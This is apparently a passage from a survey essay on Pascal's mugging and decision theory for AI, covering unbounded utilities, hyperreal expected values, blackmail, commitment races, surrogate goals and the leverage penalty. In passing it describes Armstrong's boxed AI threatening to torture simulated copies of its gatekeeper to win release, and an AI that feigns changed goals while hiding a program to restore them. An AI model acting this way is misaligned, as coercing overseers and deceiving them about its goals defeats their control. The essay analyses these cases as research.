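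The objection is a good one. The theorem shows that expected utilities fail to converge when unbounded utility is combined with a prior that ignores how much is at stake, such as the simplicity prior. It doesn't show that unbounded utility is incoherent by itself. If the prior falls fast enough as the stakes rise, as it would under Hanson's leverage penalty, an unbounded utility function can have finite expected values. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* shows that if the sum converges in every order before the AI sees some evidence, it still does so afterwards, as long as the evidence had a positive probability. A threat could then still change the AI's decision, but it couldn't prevent the AI from reaching a decision.

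De Blanc thinks the simplest approach may be to bound the utility function. The expected utility then lies between the best and worst values, and the sum always converges. A bound also limits how much the number of lives can add to the compliance rule. The other three suggestions don't deal directly with the size of the sender's claim.

### AIXI and continuous utility functions

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It uses a form of the simplicity prior over all computable environments and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. De Blanc names it as an example of an agent that compares policies by expected utility. In its usual form, though, AIXI receives rewards of limited size and gives later ones less weight, so its total reward has an upper limit and its expected utilities converge.

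Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace total reward with a much wider class of utility functions, which can depend on the entire history of actions and perceptions. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once, at any time, for a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step always earns a larger reward.

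Continuity also rules out the agents in de Blanc's theorem, at least if there are only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, as Wyeth and Hutter assume. For example, the utility of the agent that counts green lights before the first red one rises without limit as the run of green lights gets longer. To be continuous at an endless run, the function would need an infinite value there, but Wyeth and Hutter's utilities are always finite.

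The same thing happens with any unbounded function. Some history has a utility above 1, another has a utility above 2, and so on. Infinitely many of these histories must share a first step, infinitely many of those must share a second step, and continuing in this way gives a single endless history. Every initial stretch of it has continuations with arbitrarily high utility, so no stretch is long enough to determine its utility. A continuous utility function in this setting is therefore bounded.

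With a bounded utility function, the threatened agent would have at least one best policy, and a definite choice unless two policies tied for best. That choice might still be to obey. If the function's lower limit were as bad as 10^30 deaths, the grid example would have much the same result as before.

Wyeth and Hutter also examine hypotheses that stop making predictions after some point. One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies or, as they propose, as ignorance about what comes next. An agent can handle this ignorance by assuming the worst outcome that the missing predictions allow. This rule always gives a finite value when utility is bounded but can give an infinite one when it is unbounded, so it doesn't remove de Blanc's problem. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says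 that any application to safety would come much later.

### Hyperreal expected utilities

In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes keeping unbounded utility but changing the number system. He argues that the trouble comes from having only one positive infinity, which makes all infinitely valuable options equal. He uses the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes many infinite ones, and represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its running totals. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 + … is represented by 1, 2, 3, …, which Ord calls ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω. Of the two actions at the start of this section, the one that was better under every hypothesis comes out better by almost exactly 1.

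This works well when one running total eventually stays above another. If the totals keep changing places, the comparison depends on an ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of positions in the sequence count as large. Ord considers the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The sum is positive and infinite if the odd positions count as large, and negative and infinite if the even positions do.

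The alternating series in the table behaves the same way. Its totals are negative at odd positions and positive at even ones, so the AI would refuse under some ultrafilters and obey under others. Ord himself accepts only the comparisons that hold under every ultrafilter, and on that approach neither option is better. De Blanc's sums contain huge terms of both signs, so an agent that used Ord's method would probably often find that neither option is better.

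If the AI committed itself to one ultrafilter, every sum would have a value. But nobody can specify an ultrafilter in finitely many words, so no programmer could program one into the AI, and Ord admits that the choice would be arbitrary. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) also makes this point, though it reports that Elias Schmied regards the proposal as a real philosophical advance. Ord suggests that averaging over all ultrafilters might settle some of these cases, but he hasn't found a satisfactory way to define the average.

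The order of the terms also matters. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n if that happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2^n. Each toss therefore contributes 1 to the expected winnings, and adding these contributions toss by toss gives ω. Ord instead goes through the possible winnings 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, most of which have no chance of occurring, and gets a much smaller infinite number, about log2(ω). An AI's designers would have to choose an order for its hypotheses, and the AI's decision about the grid could depend on their choice.

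Ord thinks his theory weakens the case for bounded utility, since people shouldn't change their values in ordinary cases to avoid a technical problem in infinite ones. That seems a fair reply to anyone who wants a bound only to make sums converge. However, hyperreal values violate one of the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is roughly that no outcome is infinitely better than another. A commenter on Ord's forum post *Evaluating the infinite* asked why anyone who drops that condition should still maximise expected utility. Ord replied that the condition is obviously false where infinite values are possible. He thinks a version of the theorem would survive without it, but acknowledged that checking this would take some care.

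Even when Ord's method gives the threatened AI a definite choice, that choice may be to comply. Suppose obeying and refusing both have infinite expected utility, and differ only in that obeying leads to 1,000 deaths in the blackouts and refusing leads to 10^10 expected deaths from the sender's threat. Ordinary arithmetic can't rank the two options. If the AI takes its hypotheses in the same order for both, obeying comes out ahead by 10^10 − 1,000 lives in the hyperreals, so the AI hands over the grid. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical. He doubts that changing the values we assign to such options is the remedy, and would rather limit how much morality can demand of us.

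## Treating the threat as blackmail (2010–2021)

A high bound on utility doesn't protect the grid AI from the intruder who has taken control of a data centre and threatens the 100,000 digital people living there. But he broke in because he expected the AI to comply, and he might not have tried if he had expected it to refuse.

### Simulated people as hostages

In 2010 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment about an AI kept in a sealed box. The AI can talk to its gatekeeper, Dave, only through a text terminal, and it has failed to persuade him to release it. As Dave gets up to leave, the AI threatens to make millions of exact, conscious copies of him and torture each one for what will feel like a thousand years. It also suggests that Dave may be one of the copies, but the threat has force even if he is sure he isn't.

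One commenter said that he would always press the reset button in such a situation, and so would never be in it. An AI that knew him well enough to copy him would also know that the threat was pointless. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory the year before, was more worried. He pointed out that an AI that cares about people could face the same extortion from an AI that doesn't, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could not. Bostrom similarly warned in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI might threaten to mistreat conscious simulations, or promise to reward them, to influence others.

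Other commenters replied that a blackmailer could threaten paperclips as well as people. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, imagine someone who tells a paperclip-making AI that he controls the universe and will destroy every paperclip in it unless the AI gives him a few resources. They suggest that a 10^-12 probability that he is telling the truth could be enough to make the AI comply.

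However, a blackmailer can't threaten a paperclip AI with paperclips he makes himself, because making a paperclip and then melting it leaves the world with as many as before. He has to destroy paperclips that the AI already has or stop it from making more. By contrast, he can make the world worse by creating people on his own computers and torturing them.

A threat to shut people down without torturing them can belong with either case, depending on what the AI counts. If it counts deaths, as the grid AI does, creating 100,000 people and killing them is 100,000 deaths worse than leaving the computer off. If it counts years of happy life, people who live happily for a month before the shutdown make the world slightly better than it would have been without the threat. This AI would still give in to save them, but it might prefer being extorted to not being threatened. One commenter imagined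 a paperclip AI that feigns panic and makes small concessions so that extortionists will make billions more paperclips to hold to ransom.

Wei Dai thought that an AI that cares about people would negotiate at a disadvantage, like a side with one hostage facing a side with a hundred. The reply was that the two sides' utilities have no common scale, so the number of hostages doesn't by itself determine who should give way. That is true of ideal bargainers, but an AI that follows the compliance rule is more likely to comply when a hundred hostages are threatened than when one is.

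The fault may lie in how the AI responds to threats, not in its caring about simulated people. Kidnappers who held nine-tenths of humanity could make terrible demands of the remaining tenth, but hardly anyone would conclude that people shouldn't care about each other.

### Telling threats from trades

Yudkowsky commented on Armstrong's post that it seemed obviously right to ignore all blackmail but respond to offers of trade that benefit both sides. He said he wasn't sure how to derive this, because it relied on parts of decision theory that nobody had yet worked out.

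One obstacle is that a threat and an offer can have the same payoffs. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and asks for ten dollars to turn it down. He is offering a trade if he plays it because he enjoys it, but he is extorting people if he plays it so that they will pay him to stop. In both cases the listener must choose between the noise and losing ten dollars, but only the extortionist would stop playing if he knew that nobody would ever pay.

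*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online analysis of when extortion works, defines extortion by comparison with a default, such as what the threatener would do if he were simply pursuing his own goals. A trade makes both sides better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make his victim worse off, usually in a way that would also hurt himself. But the default is often hard to identify. The online essay *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that once two parties have started bargaining, the default is no longer possible, and that without a baseline "abstaining from doing harm looks exactly like doing good". Its author suspects that people call a deal blackmail when they instinctively want to reject it. If so, a rule against giving in to blackmail relies on instinct to decide which deals are blackmail, and an AI may not have that instinct.

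A more precise test is what the other party would do if he thought the AI ignored incentives. Suppose a man demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. This is extortion if he would have rescued the child anyway, but he is selling a service if he cares nothing for the child. A laboratory that has run out of money and must end its simulation is making the AI an offer when it asks for help with the electricity bill. The intruder in the data centre is an extortionist because he would have no reason to harm anyone if he thought the AI would ignore him.

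This test favours people with bad motives. A man who made himself hate the simulated people could present his threat to kill them as an offer to spare them. Commenters on Armstrong's post discussed an AI that tortures people because it likes to, so its offer to stop would count as a trade. One noted that the AI might have decided a billion years earlier to acquire the taste, to give itself better material for blackmail.

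Miller and colleagues consider a negotiator who must agree on how to split $100 and refuses to take less than $80. They think this is close to blackmail, but can't easily say how it differs from a demand for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. An AI with too broad a definition of blackmail might be unable to buy off some enemies when that would be wise. These borderline cases matter for a general theory of bargaining, but they matter less for shutdown threats, because a stranger who threatens to kill people he would otherwise have left alone is an extortionist on any of these definitions.

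### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

In their 2017 paper on functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can perfectly predict whether the victim will pay, and starts the program only if they will.

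A victim who considers the threat only after the blackmail letter arrives pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, favours paying because the victim can no longer prevent the letter from arriving. But the blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw that the victim would reason this way.

Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure and takes into account everything that depends on that output, including the blackmailer's prediction. If the victim's procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program or sends a letter. If it outputs "pay", the victim loses $1,000. The theory therefore recommends refusing. Updateless decision theory also recommends refusing, but for a slightly different reason. An agent who follows it chooses the rule that would have looked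 best before the letter came, and keeps to it afterwards.

An AI with either theory refuses threats only when a policy of refusing leads to better results, which depends on who might threaten it and how they would react. Refusing doesn't deter a threatener who ignores the AI's policy, so an AI that expects to meet only such threateners should give in.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that this confuses being a fortunate kind of person with making a rational choice. Someone holding the letter can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and Schwarz thinks it would be foolish to lose the million. A reputation for such foolishness may well be useful, but that doesn't make it rational. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory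 meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them and be miserable, even though he already exists.

A defender can answer that someone who refuses would never have received the letter, because the blackmailer predicts perfectly. This is true in the case as described, but real blackmailers make mistakes. A person who always refuses will sometimes receive a letter from someone who wrongly expected her to pay, and will then lose the million. Her policy costs less than paying only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than one time in a thousand.

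The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in 2019, using a case in which an agent chooses between two boxes. The left box is free but may contain a bomb that would burn the agent to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor, who is wrong once in 10^24 predictions, put a bomb in the left box only if she foresaw that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that she foresaw this, so the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because the agent knows that taking the left box means a horrible death and that the right one costs only $100.

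Defenders replied that someone prepared to take the left box would almost never find a bomb in it. She would save $100 in all but about one in 10^24 cases, so the policy is worth having for anyone who values her life at less than $10^26. MacAskill's point is that this average doesn't help an agent who can see the bomb. He also objected that small details of how the predictor works can abruptly change the theory's advice. Under the theory, the agent's choice affects the prediction if the predictor relies on the agent's reasoning, but not if she relies only on a trait that happens to go with that reasoning.

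Schwarz and MacAskill have a strong case about what a person should do once the letter or the bomb is there. But the designers of the grid AI choose its behaviour before anybody threatens it. They could accept both objections and still build it to refuse, just as a government might forbid its officials to pay ransoms.

The averages also depend on the stakes. If the bomb would kill 10^30 people, the policy of taking the left box would kill 10^30 × 10^-24 = 1,000,000 people in expectation to save $100. An agent that chose its policy by expected lives would therefore pay for the right box. The stakes matter in the same way for shutdown threats when some of the people who make them cannot be deterred.

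### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

Suppose a share s of the people who could threaten the AI will do so whatever its policy, and will always carry out the threat if it refuses. A share r will threaten it only if they expect to gain from doing so, and the rest will never threaten it. Let c be the AI's loss from obeying and H the harm done by carrying out a threat.

If the AI always obeys, both kinds of people threaten it, and it loses (s + r) × c on average for each possible threatener. If it always refuses, only the share s threaten it, and it loses s × H. Refusing is therefore better when

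s × H < (s + r) × c,

or, after dividing by s × c and rearranging, when

r / s > H / c − 1.

With H = 10^9 lives and c = 10^6 lives, r must be more than 999 times s, so refusing is better only if fewer than one in a thousand of the people who would threaten an obedient AI would also threaten one that always refused. For the intruder in the data centre, H was 50,000 expected deaths and c was 1,000. If everyone who might threaten the AI made demands like his, r would have to be more than 49 times s.

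The requirement grows in proportion to the harm. With c fixed at 10^6 lives:

| Harm H, in lives | r must exceed s by a factor of | Refusing always loses if s is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 10^9 | 999 | 0.001 |
| 10^12 | 999,999 | 10^-6 |
| 10^30 | about 10^24 | 10^-24 |

The last column follows from the fact that s and r can't add up to more than 1.

Threateners who can't be deterred could include fanatics, people who hate the hostages, and badly designed machines that make threats automatically. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that members of the mafia may gain respect by carrying out threats, so some threateners might benefit even when a particular victim refuses. Even if s is zero, some people who respond to incentives may wrongly expect the AI to give in, and carry out the threat when it doesn't. When H is a thousand times c, refusing is then better only if they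 make that mistake less than once in a thousand times.

The AI could reduce its losses by refusing only some of the time. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule of this kind for dividing twelve sweets. If someone offers you five and keeps seven, you accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that he expects slightly less than the six he would get from a fair split. This removes his reason to make unfair offers, but you don't have to reject all of them.

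The same idea works for some threats. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, which would cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If she always presses it when he refuses, the threat is worth making only if he pays more than one time in three. Bob can therefore pay slightly less often than that and give her no reason to threaten him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing.

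Bob does better still if he can retaliate. Suppose he has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he will certainly press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat would then cost her $2,500, so she would gain on average from making it only if he paid more than five times in seven. But a sender who has no simulation loses nothing when the AI refuses, and an anonymous sender is hard to retaliate against. People therefore have a reason to send such messages if the AI obeys them even occasionally.

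Most importantly, deterrence has limited value. Refusing can save at most c for each possible threatener, because that is all the AI would have lost by obeying. The loss from refusing, s × H, has no limit if H has none. For any fixed s above zero, refusing is worse than obeying once H is greater than c / s. If s is 10^-15 and obeying would lose a million lives, the AI should obey any threat to more than 10^21 people. Obeying once may invite further demands, but that only raises c to a larger finite number.

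In the original grid example, H is 10^30 and c is 1,000. Even if everyone who couldn't be deterred by a refusal could be tempted by obedience, so that s + r = 1, the AI would obey if s was more than 10^-27. This is the same threshold as when it judged the message on arrival, so choosing a policy in advance makes no difference here.

In practice s would fall as the number of threatened lives rose, since fewer people can threaten 10^30 lives than can threaten a thousand. But under a simplicity prior, s can fall much more slowly than the number of lives rises, so a policy-based AI with that prior and an unbounded utility function would still obey the stranger who threatens 3^^^^3 lives, if its expected utilities converged. If utility is instead bounded so that the worst possible outcome is as bad as ten billion deaths, s × H can never be more than s × 10^10. When s + r = 1, the AI then refuses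 any demand that would cause 1,000 deaths, as long as s is below 10^-7.

This also qualifies Yudkowsky's claim, quoted in the blog post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. A rock can't respond to threats, so nobody gains by threatening it. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. Threateners who can't be deterred are another problem, since they would threaten even a rock. An AI that gave in to them would do better than the rock, if it could tell them apart from everyone else.

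### Commitment races

An AI that could recognise undeterrable threateners might decide to pay only them. But then anyone who wanted its money would have a reason to become undeterrable. He could bind himself to carry out the threat whatever the AI does, perhaps by leaving it to a machine he can't switch off, and then show the AI that he has done this. The AI's policy would therefore move some threateners from the share r to the share s.

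The AI could respond by making itself unable to give in before the intruder binds himself. If he knows it has done this, he gains nothing by binding himself. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race. He compared it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. In the data centre, the equivalent is that 100,000 people die and the intruder gets nothing.

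Kokotajlo worries that each side wants to commit itself as early as possible, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. Learning more can be a disadvantage. In a game of chicken, a driver who sees that the other has no steering wheel has a reason to swerve, so she might do better with her eyes shut. An AI that rushed to commit itself might later find that it had misunderstood what its opponent would do or ruled out a trade it would have wanted.

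Better prediction might not prevent this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two programs that can read each other's code. The threatener could foresee that the victim will refuse and give up, or, just as plausibly, the threatener could bind itself to carrying out the threat and the victim could foresee that and pay. If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may win, because its opponent will notice any commitment it makes and adapt.

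A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone would check an opponent's commitment, when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one. Someone replied that the opponent might already have committed to punishing anyone who refused to check. But the victim hasn't checked that earlier commitment either, and would need some reason to believe in it. An updateless AI might avoid the problem by deciding in advance to ignore any evidence that a threat is credible. This deters threateners who know about the decision, but not one who had already committed without considering how the AI would respond.

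Refusal therefore seems most useful against extortionists who watch the AI and haven't yet committed themselves. That probably describes most human extortionists, who prefer victims likely to pay. Other advanced AIs are harder to judge, because they might be much better at committing themselves.

### Changing the AI's goals

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could protect itself by changing its utility function. In their paper's opening story, an AI that makes paperclips worries that somebody could force it to change its goals by threatening to kill many people or destroy paperclips. It therefore adopts an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know.

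Changing its goals can be rational even for an AI that judges each threat when it arrives. If the AI foresees threats, it can take into account that the change will lead fewer people to threaten it. Miller and colleagues think such a change will usually make sense only if the AI expects to do better by its existing goals, cares how others treat it, and can let them see at least part of its new utility function.

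An AI that has changed its goals may find it difficult to show this to others. They have reason to be suspicious, because the AI would do even better if it kept its old goals and convinced them that it had changed. It might also have hidden a program that will restore the old goals later. Even an honest AI that can rewrite its goals once can presumably do so again, which makes its commitments less convincing.

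Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI could respond to long-shot threats by coming to value revenge on anyone who makes them, or by ceasing to care about the improbable disasters they describe. The second change would protect the grid AI from the message about 10^30 people. But the AI has to approve the change by its existing goals, which count the improbable deaths in full. If the threat raises the probability of the deaths by 10^-20, ignoring it means 10^10 expected deaths, while refusing a demand saves only 1,000 lives. The change would have to deter ten million such demands to be worthwhile, and more if senders named larger numbers. An AI that reasons this way would probably keep the goals that make it vulnerable. Its designers could give it different goals from the start, but then they would be correcting the utility function themselves instead of relying on the AI to do it.

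They also suggest that an AI could turn the threat to its advantage. A paperclip-making AI that expects to meet enemies could visibly change itself to hate green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make as many green paperclips as they could, which would serve its original goal.

### Harmless things to threaten

Surrogate goals use a similar trick, but they aim to make threats harmless instead of profitable. Tobias Baumann, who researches the risk of vast future suffering, proposed them in 2018. He is not the philosopher Peter Baumann who replied to Bostrom. His example is the goal of preventing anybody from making a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. Nobody is likely to make such a sphere except to carry out a threat against the AI, so the goal should rarely affect what the AI does.

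Suppose the grid AI dislikes the sphere as much as it dislikes the deaths of 100,000 digital people. The intruder can now get what he wants by threatening to make the sphere. If the AI refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless lump of platinum and everyone in the data centre survives.

For this to work, the intruder has to know about the surrogate goal, believe it is genuine, and find the sphere at least as convenient to threaten. The AI must also respond to threats about the sphere as it would to threats about people, because giving in more readily would attract more extortion, while giving in less readily would lead extortionists to threaten people again.

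A surrogate goal is most useful where refusal would do the most harm. In the model above, if nine out of ten undeterrable threateners chose the sphere, a policy of refusing would lead to nine-tenths fewer deaths. The rest might include people who hate the hostages, for whom the sphere would be a poor substitute. The AI would still lose c whenever it obeyed, so extortion would remain profitable if it was before.

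The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2021 and called it a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their model, people delegate a negotiation to representatives, such as AI systems, without knowing how the representatives will settle it. The people can change the representatives' instructions before the negotiation starts. The change is safe if everyone is certain to do at least as well as they would have under the old instructions, however the representatives would have negotiated.

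Alice and Bob's quarrel shows how this could work. Suppose they both use representatives, and neither knows whether Bob's will pay or refuse. Without conceding anything about who ought to win, they agree that if Alice's representative would have pressed the button, it will press a fake one instead, which costs her $400 and Bob nothing. Both representatives must treat the fake button as they would have treated the real one. If Bob's representative would have paid $1,000, it still pays, and nobody is worse off. If it would have refused, Alice saves $100 and Bob saves $10,000.

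The arrangement depends on the representatives negotiating the same way when failure has milder consequences. If Bob's representative notices that the fake button is harmless and stops paying, Alice is worse off and has no reason to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that representatives treat games with the same strategic structure alike. This is easier to arrange for programs than for people, because one can inspect a program's instructions.

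Neither proposal helps much against a threat that is very unlikely to be real. The sender has almost certainly made up the 10^30 people, so refusing would hardly ever lead to real killings that the sphere or the fake button could replace. The harm comes from obeying, which causes blackouts that kill 1,000 people. If the AI disliked the sphere as much as 10^30 deaths, the sender could threaten to make one, which would be much easier to believe.

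## Lowering the probability of enormous claims (2011–2017)

An AI that refuses threats as a policy, or that has a surrogate goal, still multiplies its remaining doubt about the sender's message by 10^30. Another approach is to make the probability the AI assigns to the sender's claim fall at least as fast as the number of threatened people rises, so that the sender gains nothing by naming a larger number.

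### Shrinking estimates towards experience

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that a rough estimate of an action's value needs adjusting towards what we already know about the value of actions in general. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and very few restaurants are perfect.

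His model uses a bell curve, or normal distribution, for how much good actions usually do. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates an action's value at X, and the error in such estimates has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is

X / (1 + s²).

If the estimate is 10 and s is 1, the adjusted value is 5. If s is 10, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 20, the adjusted value is only about 0.1. Karnofsky treats a mugger's claim of size X as an estimate whose error is also X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which falls from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Someone who only assigned a 99.99% chance to the claim being worthless would still value it at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases.

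In the grid example, if one standard deviation is 1,000 lives, the sender's claim about 10^30 people is 10^27 standard deviations from the mean. Its adjusted value is 10^-27 standard deviations, or 10^-24 lives, so the AI keeps control of the grid.

This depends heavily on how fast the bell curve falls. Ten standard deviations from the mean, its height is about 2 × 10^-22 of its peak. The philosopher Toby Ord commented under the post that neither a normal distribution nor a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, is correct for a mugger's claim. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Yet a normal distribution gives a charity only about one chance in hundreds of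 billions of being more than seven standard deviations from the median, so the model almost rules out a difference that seems to exist already.

The reply also describes an imaginary coin that always lands heads if the enormous claim is true and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after dozens of heads in a row. Under Karnofsky's curve, about 72 heads would make a value of 10 standard deviations as probable as a value of zero. The grid AI would need about 7 × 10^53 heads to consider a value of 10^27 standard deviations as probable as zero.

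A curve that falls more gently avoids this. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises. If the probability were proportional to 1/X^(3/2), the threat to 10^30 people would start with a probability of about 10^-45 and an expected loss of 10^-15 lives. The AI would ignore the threat, but 150 heads in a row would raise its probability to about one half.

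A simplicity prior fails Karnofsky's test, as the 2007 threat showed. His own prior came from ordinary life, and he trusted his intuitions about extravagant claims more than the model. That seems sensible for someone choosing between charities. But an AI's designers can't choose a prior merely because it makes the AI refuse. They need some reason to think enormous claims are as improbable as the prior makes them.

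### The leverage penalty

Hanson had already suggested a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Other commenters had proposed that worlds where vast numbers of people are hurt are improbable. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such harm correlates little with what any random person claims to be able to cause. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik calls this the most popular resolution on the original thread. Yudkowsky later named it the leverage penalty.

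*Pascal's Muggle* argues for it by counting. The argument assumes that at most ten events in anyone's life can largely determine her fate, and that at most ten people can be solely responsible for each event, in the loose sense that the outcome depends on no one else's decision. A world of M people then contains at most 100 × M pairs of a person and someone who decides her fate. Anyone who decides the fate of N people belongs to N of these pairs, so at most 100 × M/N people can do so. A person picked at random has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them.

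The figure of 100 is arbitrary, so call it k. Before the AI has any evidence about its own position, the difference in the compliance rule can be at most about k/N, and the expected saving from obeying is at most

(k/N) × N = k.

If the sender changes the number of people from 10^30 to 10^40, the stakes become ten billion times larger, but the AI becomes ten billion times less likely to control what happens to them, so the two changes cancel. With k set at 1 for simplicity, obeying a threat that comes with no evidence saves one life in expectation, however many people are threatened, so the AI won't cause 1,000 deaths to obey it.

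*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty leads to strange beliefs about ordinary matters. Trillions of people might live in the coming centuries, so we would have to start out believing there was only about a one in a trillion chance that we could do anything about global warming. But about 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome those starting odds, and we have far more than that about when we live and what carbon dioxide does.

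Yudkowsky makes the same point about the whole future. If the galaxies we can reach might support roughly 10^80 centuries of life, and the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived are jointly responsible for whether that happens, the prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he estimates that we receive a megabit a second through our eyes. Looking around a room can therefore be enough to convince someone, despite the penalty, that she lives on Earth before anyone has settled the galaxies.

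Serious trouble begins when the number of lives is so large that no possible evidence could overcome the penalty.

### The agent who stays unmoved when the sky opens

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. The man he asks puts the probability at about one in 10^(10^100) and refuses. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes, a gap opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream, but the man still refuses. He accepts that the stranger may well run the universe, but not that his five dollars could save so many people.

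To change his mind he would need about 10^100 bits of evidence, more than any human brain can take in. It would always be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience. In practice, he says, he might as well have given the claim a probability of zero. The stranger then vanishes, and the offer is no longer available.

A few days later, at the physics institute where the man works, a colleague brings him a theory of dark energy. Her equations are simple and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. He works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers that support 10^(10^100) people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so everybody now alive would have an enormous influence over them. He therefore tells her that the equations must be wrong. Sharing the responsibility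 among all the humans who have ever lived would barely reduce each person's influence, because dividing by ten trillion removes only 13 of the number's 10^100 digits.

An AI that reasoned like the physicist would reject good theories because they implied that it was too important, which is worse than losing five dollars. It could instead accept a theory that made the same predictions for every telescope but added an obstacle to creating the people. If the obstacle took 50 bits to describe, a simplicity prior would make that theory about 10^15 times less probable than the original, but the leverage penalty on the original is far larger. The AI would then make good predictions about the telescopes but wrong ones about anything that depended on the obstacle.

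### Evidence worth a billion lives

Yudkowsky noticed a partial way out only shortly before he published the post. The man in the alley doesn't have to believe the stranger in order to pay him. Suppose he would have put the chance of seeing the sky open that morning at less than one in a billion, and that the stranger would certainly open it if he were telling the truth. Seeing it then multiplies the probability of the stranger's story by at least a billion, from 1/N to 10^9/N. The expected number of lives saved is

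(10^9/N) × N = 10^9.

Saving a billion lives for five dollars is an excellent bargain, so he pays. He would pay just as readily if the stranger had said 3^^^4 lives instead of 3^^^3, because how much he will give up depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number of lives claimed.

For the grid AI, evidence of a billion to one would therefore justify meeting a demand even if that killed up to a billion people. A sender can still control the AI, but only by producing evidence.

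If the AI relied only on a leverage penalty, a sender could also get his way by haggling. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the target values a stranger's offer at exactly one life for five dollars. The target asks whether the stranger would save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and the stranger agrees. The smaller offer is 500 times as probable, so it is also worth one life, and the target pays the penny. A sender could similarly demand control of the grid for one second at a time, threatening a different group of 10^25 people each time. If a day of control would kill 1,000 people and the harm is spread evenly, each second means an expected loss of about 0.012 lives. Ignoring each threat means an expected loss of one life, so the AI would give in 86,400 times and give up control of the grid for the whole day.

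*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* recommends a penalty exactly proportional to the reward because this is supposed to stop a mugger from splitting one large request into many small ones. In its example, the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of asking for 20 dollars once, and an agent whose probabilities fell faster than the reward rose might pay the pennies but refuse the 20 dollars. This objection to steeper penalties is fair, since Karnofsky's formula values one claim of 1,000 at about 0.001 but 1,000 separate claims of 1 at 500 in total. However, a proportional penalty has the same weakness, because it gives every offer the same value whatever its size.

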